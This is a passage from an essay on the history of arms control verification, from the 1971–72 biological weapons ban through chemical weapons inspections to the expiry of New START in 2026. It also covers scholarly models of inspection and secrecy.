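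She argues that a government has no reason to sign an agreement if it is sure its rival will cheat. If political change makes the government less sure, an agreement becomes worth the risk, but only with enough monitoring to catch the rival if it does cheat. This explains why the two sides wanted such intrusive inspections just as they were becoming friendlier, which improving relations alone do not explain.

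The theory fits the earlier 1980s less well, because the Soviet Union also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984 and no treaty followed. Vaynman distinguishes Gorbachev from his predecessors, and Gorbachev did replace senior officials and change policy far more than they had. But those actions also gave American officials evidence that he wanted limits, so it is hard to tell whether uncertainty mattered or they were simply learning that he was serious. Vaynman also acknowledges that precise accounts from Moscow are scarce, and infers that Soviet leaders must have had similar questions about the United States.

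Verification came closest to being the binding constraint in the last months before the treaty was signed. After July 1987 the two governments agreed on which missiles to ban, and the terms of inspection were the main obstacle. But the dispute was mostly about access and secrecy, and the United States resolved much of it by reducing its demands for access.

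## 1968 to 2026: biological weapons banned without inspection, chemical weapons with it

Governments discussed banning chemical and biological weapons together until 1971, then negotiated the two bans separately. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections of military depots and private factories. In 1971 nobody could have checked either ban from outside, because a plant that makes nerve gas or anthrax can look like an ordinary factory in a satellite photograph. Poor monitoring therefore cannot explain why governments signed one ban more than twenty years before the other.

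### Why the biological ban came first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their production or storage. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately. Armies had used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union both held large stocks of chemical weapons, so neither was likely to give them up without firm checks. Biological weapons had been used much less. The British accepted that nobody could properly verify a ban on them, and thought the risk worth taking. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty for both.

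On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and said the United States would destroy its stock and limit its work to defence, whatever other countries did. He kept American chemical weapons in the same announcement, promising only not to use lethal ones first. The United States had no good way to check on the Soviet Union in either case, so something other than verification must explain why he treated the two kinds of weapon differently.

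The main difference was military value. Germs take days to make people ill, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. The United States also already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas, and a cheap weapon that powerful would help poorer countries more than it helped the United States. American officials could therefore favour a ban whether they thought biological weapons were useless or feared that they worked too well.

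In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans the development, production and storage of germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A country that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto an investigation. The parties also promised to keep negotiating on chemical weapons.

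Nixon's decision counts against the idea that governments always need verification before they give up a weapon, but the United States was not relying on Soviet compliance. It had already given up biological weapons, so it had very little to lose by signing the treaty, which might restrain others. According to the political explanation, governments sign unverified treaties when neither side sees much to gain by cheating. The Soviet Union turned out to see more to gain from cheating than the United States did.

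### The Soviet programme

Within about two years of signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed biological weapons under cover of making vaccines and medicines. It and the military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons programme but could not prove it.

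*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) treats the secret Soviet biological weapons programme as a failure of a treaty that relied on countries to report on themselves, and notes that defectors exposed the programme. The most important was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991, American and British teams visited four sites and found equipment that made little sense for peaceful work, including a chamber apparently meant for testing how explosions spread germs. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

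Inspectors could evidently learn a lot once someone had told them where to look, but routine visits might not have uncovered the programme in the 1970s. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and staff can clean the tanks before inspectors arrive. The size of a stock also matters little, because bacteria multiply quickly. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes divides 48 times in a day, so with enough food and space it would have 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, descendants. A country could therefore destroy all its weapons and later rebuild its stock from a few vials it had kept.

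A verified treaty was not available in 1972, when the Soviet Union was refusing compulsory inspections in every other negotiation. The alternative to an unverified ban was probably no treaty, and the Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons long before it signed one. Its weapons programme is strong evidence that states may break an unverified ban, but not that insisting on inspections would have stopped the programme.

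The lack of inspections may also have fed Soviet suspicion. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States was secretly making biological weapons too. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991.

Britain, the United States and Russia agreed on further visits in 1992, but the visits stopped within a few years. Russia would not open its military laboratories, and it wanted equal access abroad. Russian officials had by then toured plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, and the tours did not make the American drug industry more willing to accept inspections.

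### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Cold War, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add verification. In 1992 and 1993, government experts assessed 21 possible measures and concluded that none would be enough alone but that combinations could help. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, countries would declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and plants. Inspectors would make short visits to some of these sites, and one country could request an investigation of another.

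On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol text, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. These objections conflict, because the obvious way to catch more cheaters is to give inspectors more access, which would put that work and those secrets at greater risk.

The worry about secrecy was not new. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme in which Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude that in 1991 the United States passed up the chance of routine and challenge inspections in Russia, primarily to protect its own biodefence work. It had already learned how large the Soviet programme was, so it had strong reason to want inspectors there. This is the historians' judgement and not an internal record, but later events support it. In September 2001 the press revealed that American agencies had secretly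 built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant capable of growing germs, to study the threat. Washington considered this work defensive and legal, but inspectors from other countries might have disagreed.

An instrument that revealed only whether a laboratory was developing weapons would have met both American objections. But no instrument can measure purpose, and defensive research often requires making small amounts of the agent it is meant to defend against, so a ban on biological weapons is technically harder to verify than a limit on missiles. Several developing countries also wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment. Western governments refused, and better monitoring could not have resolved that dispute. Verification was a serious obstacle in 2001, but solving the verification problem might still not have produced a protocol.

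The parties returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), after the group met in August 2026 it had one five-day session left to finish a report for the 2027 review conference. Delegates had made progress on a body to advise them on new science but were still deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, much as they had been in 2001.

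### Whose sites would be open?

The chemical weapons talks continued in Geneva through the 1970s and 1980s. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in principle but wanted the country being inspected to be free to refuse them.

In March 1984, American officials drafting a chemical weapons treaty disagreed about how much of their own country to open to inspection. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted inspectors to have unimpeded access to all military and government-owned sites. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed this. According to a CIA memorandum cited by Coe and Vaynman, they did not want another country to gain entry to secret sites unrelated to chemical weapons just by lodging a complaint, and they thought the United States should not put forward "proposals it cannot itself accept".

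They were writing for an internal meeting, so the worry was probably genuine. The motives of the Defense Secretary's office are less clear. It may have thought nothing less would catch Soviet cheating, or expected a Soviet refusal that would spare the United States from opening its own sites. The draft that Vice-President George Bush presented in Geneva that April largely followed the office's approach. Soviet diplomats complained that it was lopsided because the Soviet state owned almost everything in its country, while private American companies would be less exposed to inspection.

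In August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections that the host country could not refuse. As in the missile talks, the United States then began to withdraw its support for inspections anywhere at any time, and by 1991 it backed a narrower scheme.

The treaty came more than five years after the Soviet Union conceded on inspection, which suggests that Soviet resistance to inspection was not the binding constraint. In December 1987, four months after the concession, the United States resumed production of chemical weapons after an 18-year break. Until May 1991, it also wanted to keep a small part of its stock while any country capable of making chemical weapons remained outside the treaty, and to reserve the right to retaliate in kind. Neither position had much to do with whether it could detect Soviet cheating.

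By the time the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, Iraq had used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and American troops had gone to war with Iraq in 1991 expecting gas attacks. The end of the Cold War had also made the ageing American chemical stockpile less important. A worldwide ban now looked more valuable to Washington than that stockpile.

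The chemical industry helped as well. Inspectors would have to enter private plants, where they might learn about catalysts, production methods or customers. Starting in the late 1980s, governments ran trial inspections at plants in their own countries to see whether inspectors could rule out weapons production without learning these secrets. Negotiators learned from the trials which records inspectors needed and how long a visit to a large plant would take. Britain held similar exercises at its military bases and used them to develop managed access, a set of rules that lets the host hide what is unrelated to the treaty. There was no comparable agreement with the drug and biotechnology industry when governments had to decide on the biological protocol.

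New instruments were less important than these rules. The basic tool for identifying chemicals, the gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, had existed for decades, and engineers were making it small enough to carry. The instrument sends a vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, where different chemicals travel at different speeds. It then breaks up the molecules and weighs the fragments, and analysts can compare the resulting pattern with a library of known substances.

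Most American spending on monitoring research went to areas other than chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the Department of Energy budgeted about $130 million for research on cooperative monitoring in 1990, of which about $75 million was for nuclear tests. In 1991, as the chemical treaty approached, the Office warned that inspection measures needed careful thought if they were to be "more than window-dressing". It also pointed out that treaties with many members would need checks that countries without spy satellites could rely on. This was another difference from SALT, which had to satisfy only two governments.

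### How the chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections and now has 193 member countries.

A country must declare any chemical weapons and weapons plants within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. It must also declare the parts of its civilian industry that handle certain chemicals. The treaty lists these in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them:

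| | Examples | Peaceful use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Little or none | One tonne per country in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and of some inks | Moderate | For most, plants declare above 1 tonne a year and face inspection above 10 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale | Plants declare above 30 tonnes a year and face inspection above 200 |

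The schedules determine what inspectors monitor, but the ban covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or uses to harm people, whether or not it is listed. Otherwise a chemist could evade the treaty by inventing a new poison.

Inspectors check a country's declared weapons against its inventory and seal the stores. While a plant is destroying weapons, they stay on site, count the munitions going in and take samples to confirm that the agent is gone.

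At civilian plants, OPCW inspectors compare equipment and records with the plant's declaration, and look for signs that it could be making something else. They can also take samples. To protect company secrets, they can run the OPCW's spectrometer in a "blinded" mode, which reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty. The OPCW makes about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year, and nearly 5,000 plants are subject to inspection. An average plant therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of a visit in any year, although riskier plants get more attention.

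This inspection system suits chemical weapons better than it would suit biological ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and making it takes large amounts of a few ingredients that inspectors can trace. A destroyed chemical stock also can't be regrown from a small sample, as germs can.

### Declared stocks and hidden ones

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, completing the destruction of all declared stockpiles (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2023). Eight countries had declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes. Destroying these stockpiles was one of the largest acts of verified disarmament, and the earlier ban on biological weapons has produced nothing comparable.

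The destruction was also very late. The treaty allowed ten years, with a possible five-year extension, so the final deadline was 2012. Uzumcu (2024), a former head of the OPCW, recalled in a speech that there was no legal basis for extending it further. After long and sometimes fierce debates, the members let the main possessors finish late in return for more transparency. Russia finished in 2017. Inspectors knew exactly how far behind each country was, and the members chose to tolerate the delay.

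Syria is a much worse case. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Inspectors have since verified that all 27 weapons plants it declared were destroyed, and other countries destroyed the chemicals it handed over in 2014. But the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) states that Syria's declaration still cannot be considered accurate and complete. Only seven of the 26 problems the organisation had raised since 2014 had been resolved by May 2026. Syria had declared 26 locations, and more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme.

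Inspectors had known for years that Syria's declaration had gaps, but under President Bashar al-Assad they could not get satisfactory answers. After his government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave them documents, access and interviews with former weapons experts. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By August inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports. In Libya, a new government also declared hidden mustard gas shells after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011.

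Monitoring partly worked in Syria, since it revealed that the government was withholding information. But the government was unwilling to show inspectors the rest, and no other governments were willing and able to force it to. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in 2021, with little effect on Assad. The Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026) announced in July 2026 that the council had approved restoring those rights.

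Cooperation has not solved every problem. In August 2025 Assad's former experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the new authorities to leave them in place, but had to postpone its visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) says that inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders.

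Poisonings of individuals are even harder for inspectors to prevent. The OPCW verified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Members added Novichok agents to the convention's schedules only in 2019. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had died in prison two years earlier, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found naturally in a frog. In July, Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over both cases, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

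A laboratory can make enough poison to kill one person in quantities far below those that inspectors track. Failing to detect it is a small failure by the standard of adequate verification, because a few grams do not change a military balance. Making the poison is still a violation, but routine inspections were never likely to catch it.

### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

Under the treaty, a member that suspects another of hiding weapons can demand a challenge inspection at any site in that country, declared or not. The host cannot refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty.

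The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours. The host could therefore have about five days between the first warning and the start of the search. While they wait, inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles, which makes it harder to drive weapons away. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours to search.

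Under managed access, which applies throughout, the host can remove secret papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit sampling to a test for relevant chemicals. It can let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of showing them the whole building. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a violation.

American officials quarrelled over this part of the treaty in 1984, and negotiators spent years protecting it against abuse. No member has used it. The United States has accused several other members, including Russia and Iran, of violations without demanding an inspection of any of them.

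An inspection that found nothing could leave the accuser worse off than no inspection. The accuser would have to name a site, which might reveal how it got its information. If the host had cleaned up in time, the inspectors' report would look like proof of innocence. The accuser might also face a demand to inspect one of its own sites in return. The United States prepared for such a demand in its 1998 law implementing the treaty. The law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty contains no such exception.

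Governments have preferred less confrontational methods. After the Salisbury attack, Britain invited the OPCW to test samples on British soil instead of demanding entry to a Russian laboratory. Ukraine has done much the same, and three visits have confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained a riot-control agent, which the treaty bans as a method of warfare.

The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, since no government can be sure that others won't use it. But another government must be willing to make the demand. When allegations of chemical attacks arose in Sudan's civil war, the head of the OPCW told members in March 2026 that his staff had no authority to investigate on their own initiative. No country had made a request backed by enough evidence.

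## 2002 to 2026: treaties that ended although they could be verified

The Chemical Weapons Convention is still in force despite known violations, but several nuclear agreements ended between 2002 and 2026, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal, the INF Treaty and New START. Of these four, only the INF Treaty ended with one government withdrawing after it caught the other secretly breaking the treaty's central rule. New START had detailed rules for monitoring deployed warheads, so it is a good test of whether strong verification is enough to keep an agreement in force.

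### Counting warheads

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) took effect in 1994 and limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads. Gottemoeller's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a short history by the chief American negotiator of New START, explains that this was the largest number the owner had tested on that type. A heavy SS-18 therefore counted as ten warheads.

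Under START, the two sides also tracked mobile missiles from production to destruction. Inspectors counted the missiles as they left the plant, and the two sides recorded each one's serial number, or unique identifier. If inspectors later found a missile whose number was not on the base's list, it might have come from a hidden stock.

The counting rule became less accurate as both countries removed warheads from their missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that in July 2009 the United States had more than 5,900 deployed warheads by START's rules, but fewer than 2,200 by the Pentagon's count.

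START's inspections were less help with the 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty than the US and Russian governments implied. The Pentagon was counting warheads towards the treaty's limit, but Woolf points out that the treaty did not define which warheads counted and that the limit applied on only one day, 31 December 2012. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld saw no need for detailed verification because both countries planned to make the cuts anyway.

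New START, which took effect in February 2011, counted the warheads actually on each missile. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes its rules, which were simpler and cheaper to apply than START's:

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on deployed warheads | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| Warheads per missile | Fixed number for each type | Actual number on each missile |
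| Bombers | Separate counting rules | One warhead each |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile ICBMs | All ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers |
| Missile factories | Inspectors at the gate | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |
| Flight-test data | Nearly all tests | Up to five tests a year, in practice one |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |

The drop from 28 inspections under START to 18 under New START was smaller than it looks, because the ten New START inspections at bases with deployed weapons each combined two kinds of START visit. The other eight covered places such as storage sites and test ranges.

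Twice a year, each side declared how many warheads it had deployed in total and at each missile or submarine base. When inspectors arrived at a base, the host told them how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that hold the warheads. The host could cover the cones as long as inspectors could still count them.

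If one side had secretly put extra warheads on 100 of its 500 missiles, inspecting ten randomly chosen missiles in a year would have had about an 89 per cent chance of exposing at least one. With only ten altered missiles, the chance would have been about 18 per cent. The inspections were therefore good at deterring large-scale cheating but could easily miss a few extra warheads.

Each country used all 18 of its annual inspections in the first nine years. By the spring of 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, they had together made 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications about their weapons, or about six a day.

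Some critics concluded from the declarations that the United States had made concessions for reductions that Russia would have made anyway. Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads in February 2011, slightly below a limit that would not apply for another seven years. The number rose to 1,796 in 2016 and was down to 1,444 when the limit took effect.

### Two American withdrawals without a new violation

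An agreement can fail because nobody detects a violation, because governments detect one but cannot correct it, or because a party no longer wants the limit.

The ABM Treaty had already survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards, because one in the interior could help guide missile defences. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the radar came down. In 1989 Soviet leaders admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

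The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty ended because the United States changed what it wanted. Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, said that the treaty hindered American efforts to build missile defences. The official notice, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited countries and other groups seeking long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Better monitoring of Russia would not have addressed that concern. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia because Russian missiles could penetrate such defences.

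The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 limited how much uranium Iran could enrich and how far, and in return the United States and other powers lifted sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored Iran's enrichment plants, centrifuge production and uranium supply. They repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, and in 2017 the Trump administration twice certified to Congress that Iran was complying.

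President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. He also complained that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. This was a real gap, because the deal had a process for settling access disputes but did not guarantee immediate entry. Unrestricted inspections would not have addressed his other objections.

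In 2019 Iran began openly exceeding the limits, and the IAEA reported it. The inspectors could still see what Iran was doing, but the bargain that had given Iran a reason to comply no longer existed.

### A violation that Russia would not correct

The INF Treaty let a country test an intermediate-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for a ship or an aircraft. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* describes how Russia exploited this rule. Russia fired the 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range.

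INF inspections ended in 2001, and Gottemoeller thinks this left the treaty vulnerable. The old inspections might not have caught the 9M729, a cruise missile. They covered declared sites, and the inspectors who lived in Russia were stationed outside a plant that made ballistic missiles. American intelligence detected the violation without inspections, but only after Russia had tested the weapon.

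Deciding what to do next was harder. Gottemoeller raised the missile with Russian officials more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016, and they did not admit that it existed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the United States gave Russia the launcher's internal name, the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. The treaty's compliance commission met in November 2016 but made no progress. Russia later acknowledged the missile, denied that its range was banned, and accused the United States of violations.

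Mayhew and colleagues partly blame the two governments for not making full use of the commission, and suggest raising such disputes early and in private. That might have helped resolve an honest disagreement about range. But the United States had first raised the issue in private, so a lack of quiet diplomacy is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The United States left the treaty in August 2019 with the support of its NATO allies. The Trump administration had another reason to leave, since China was not a party and had many missiles of the kind the treaty banned.

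### How New START came apart

The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume.

In February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He accused the United States of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and said that NATO had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases that American inspectors now wanted to visit. He also wanted future talks to take British and French weapons into account. The worry about inspectors resembles older Soviet fears, but keeping inspectors out could not hide where the bases were, because the treaty had required Russia to declare their locations since 2011.

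Russia said it would keep to the limits but stopped sending data. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications, but also stayed within the limits. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. National technical means alone could not supply the missing information, though even full inspections would have left some uncertainty. The department did not conclude that Russia's noncompliance threatened American security.

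Poor verification did not cause the suspension. The political relationship broke down first, and the loss of monitoring followed.

In 2023 the United States offered to discuss a successor to New START without preconditions. Russia declined that December, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did too. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned this down and that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without any attempt to negotiate a replacement.

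In *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes a Russian envoy who said the treaty was not extended because the United States wanted to add warheads to existing missiles. He had an interest in blaming Washington, but the United States does have more launchers with room for extra warheads. American officials also wanted limits that covered China and new types of Russian weapons.

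### Whether cheating destroyed the treaties

Critics of arms control can instead conclude from this record that the treaties lost support because they restrained only the side that obeyed them. Russia violated the INF Treaty and then refused New START inspections, and neither brought a penalty severe enough to change its behaviour. Woolf describes a similar argument from the 1970s and 1980s, when many analysts thought that the United States would not respond to Soviet violations even if it detected them.

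This explains the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty fairly well. The main penalty available to the United States was to leave the treaty, which also freed Russia from it. More accurate monitoring would not have solved that problem, though earlier detection might have given the United States time to apply pressure before Russia deployed the missile.

Russia had apparently lost interest in the INF Treaty's limit before breaking it. An American compliance report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, lists Russia's "anti-INF [Treaty] overtures" before the missile tests as important context. Putin had complained in 2007 that other countries near Russia could have missiles that Russia could not. Russia's cheating then gave the United States less reason to keep the treaty.

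The explanation also does not fit the ABM Treaty or the Iran deal, which the United States left for other reasons. Of the four agreements, only the INF Treaty ended mainly because a government detected a violation it could not correct. In the other cases, at least one party no longer wanted the agreement on its existing terms.

### Proposals since the expiry

Two days after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. The Arms Control Association's later account does not mention such a deal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that includes China. In September, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement should already have begun and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

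On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes that China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces to make negotiations easier.

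### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

New START did not limit warheads in storage. If a treaty required countries to destroy them, a country could cheat by handing over fakes. Inspectors could look for fakes by measuring radiation, because plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies. In 1989 American scientists used a gamma-ray detector to identify a real warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. But it is difficult to take such measurements without exposing the warhead's design.

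One solution is an information barrier. A computer between the detector and the inspector checks the measurements against agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a system in the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. In a related demonstration at Los Alamos in 2000, American scientists used an information barrier to measure a real weapon component in front of Russian visitors.

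The method works for plutonium but has two weaknesses. A lump of plutonium that meets the thresholds would pass even if it was not part of a warhead. Each side also has to trust the machine. The host worries that it might secretly record the measurements, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged the green light.

Inspectors can detect a fake warhead by comparing it with one known to be real. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this without recording the warhead's design. Suppose neutrons passing through a real warhead would add 600 counts to a detector. The host secretly loads the detector with 400 counts beforehand, so a real warhead brings the total to 1,000. An object that adds 700 counts brings it to 1,100 and fails. The host could choose a false starting number to suit a fake, but the inspectors decide at random which detector to use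 on the known warhead and which on the object in question. The detector with the false number might therefore be used on the real warhead and give the wrong total. Researchers at Princeton tested the principle on metal blocks in 2016.

Between 2007 and 2015 Britain and Norway jointly practised confirming and dismantling mock warheads. Later partnerships brought in more countries, and a UN expert group on the subject should begin work in 2027. But no treaty uses these methods to confirm warheads. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the end of the Trilateral Initiative to a loss of political momentum and to unresolved technical problems, including how to authenticate the equipment. Gottemoeller adds that neither the United States nor Russia has been willing to let foreign inspectors into sensitive warhead facilities.

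New START inspectors used simpler radiation checks to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were not warheads. These checks posed little risk to the host, because a measurement that detects no neutrons reveals nothing about a warhead's design.

The ability to confirm warheads came closest to affecting the outcome in October 2020, when the Trump administration wanted to freeze all American and Russian warheads, including those in storage. Russia offered a one-year freeze along with a one-year extension of New START, on condition that the United States made no further demands. The Americans wanted to agree on how to define and verify the freeze, and the two sides reached no deal before Trump left office. A proven instrument for confirming warheads might have made an American request for verification easier to meet, but Russia had already ruled out adding conditions.

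## 1985 to 2026: how scholars explain the record

The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted about half a century without inspectors, while New START expired despite detailed rules for counting warheads. Governments' ability to check on each other cannot alone explain both outcomes. Scholars have proposed more complicated explanations, which differ mainly on whether domestic politics or the danger of being inspected does more to prevent agreements.

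### Politics first

In his 1985 studies, Allan Krass traced disputes about verification to disagreements over military doctrine, which better instruments could not resolve. Steven Miller had written in 1984 about obstacles inside governments. A president who wants a treaty has to win over the armed forces, the bureaucracy and the Senate as well as the other country.

Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) applies similar reasoning to the standard of adequate verification. Supporters and opponents of a treaty disagree about how much cheating would matter, and no measurement can settle that disagreement. They set the standard through political bargaining, so a better sensor may change their arguments without ending the dispute. Coe and Vaynman place both Krass and Gallagher among the scholars who accepted that fear of spying sometimes hindered talks but saw domestic politics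 as the greater obstacle.

The 150-kiloton limit on underground tests fits this account well. American officials called their monitoring adequate in the 1970s and inadequate in 1987, although the limit was the same and the monitoring had improved. The account explains differences between weapons less well. In 1922 the naval powers limited battleships but not aircraft, and in 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere but not underground. The same governments made both choices in each case, so something about the weapons probably mattered too.

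### A model of inspection and secrecy

The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could both save money by keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons on each side, yet they rarely agree to do so. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman object that a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors in, and they built a formal model to explain why it often refuses.

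In the model, countries A and B bargain over a dispute. In each round, A either starts a costly conflict (a war or an arms race) or offers B a share of what they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to A's monitoring and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to try to arm. Each attempt costs B something and may fail. If it succeeds, A finds out immediately. If it fails, A may still detect it, and is more likely to if B is open.

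Being open can also hurt B, because what A's inspectors learn may help A in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that without a deal, B stays closed to protect its position in a possible conflict, even though A already knows that B is trying to arm.

Under a deal, A gives B a larger share as long as B does not arm, and withdraws it if A catches B cheating. A deal without inspection is possible if the reward B risks losing is at least as large as its expected gain from cheating:

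d[a + t(1 − a)]S ≥ da(N − F) − k

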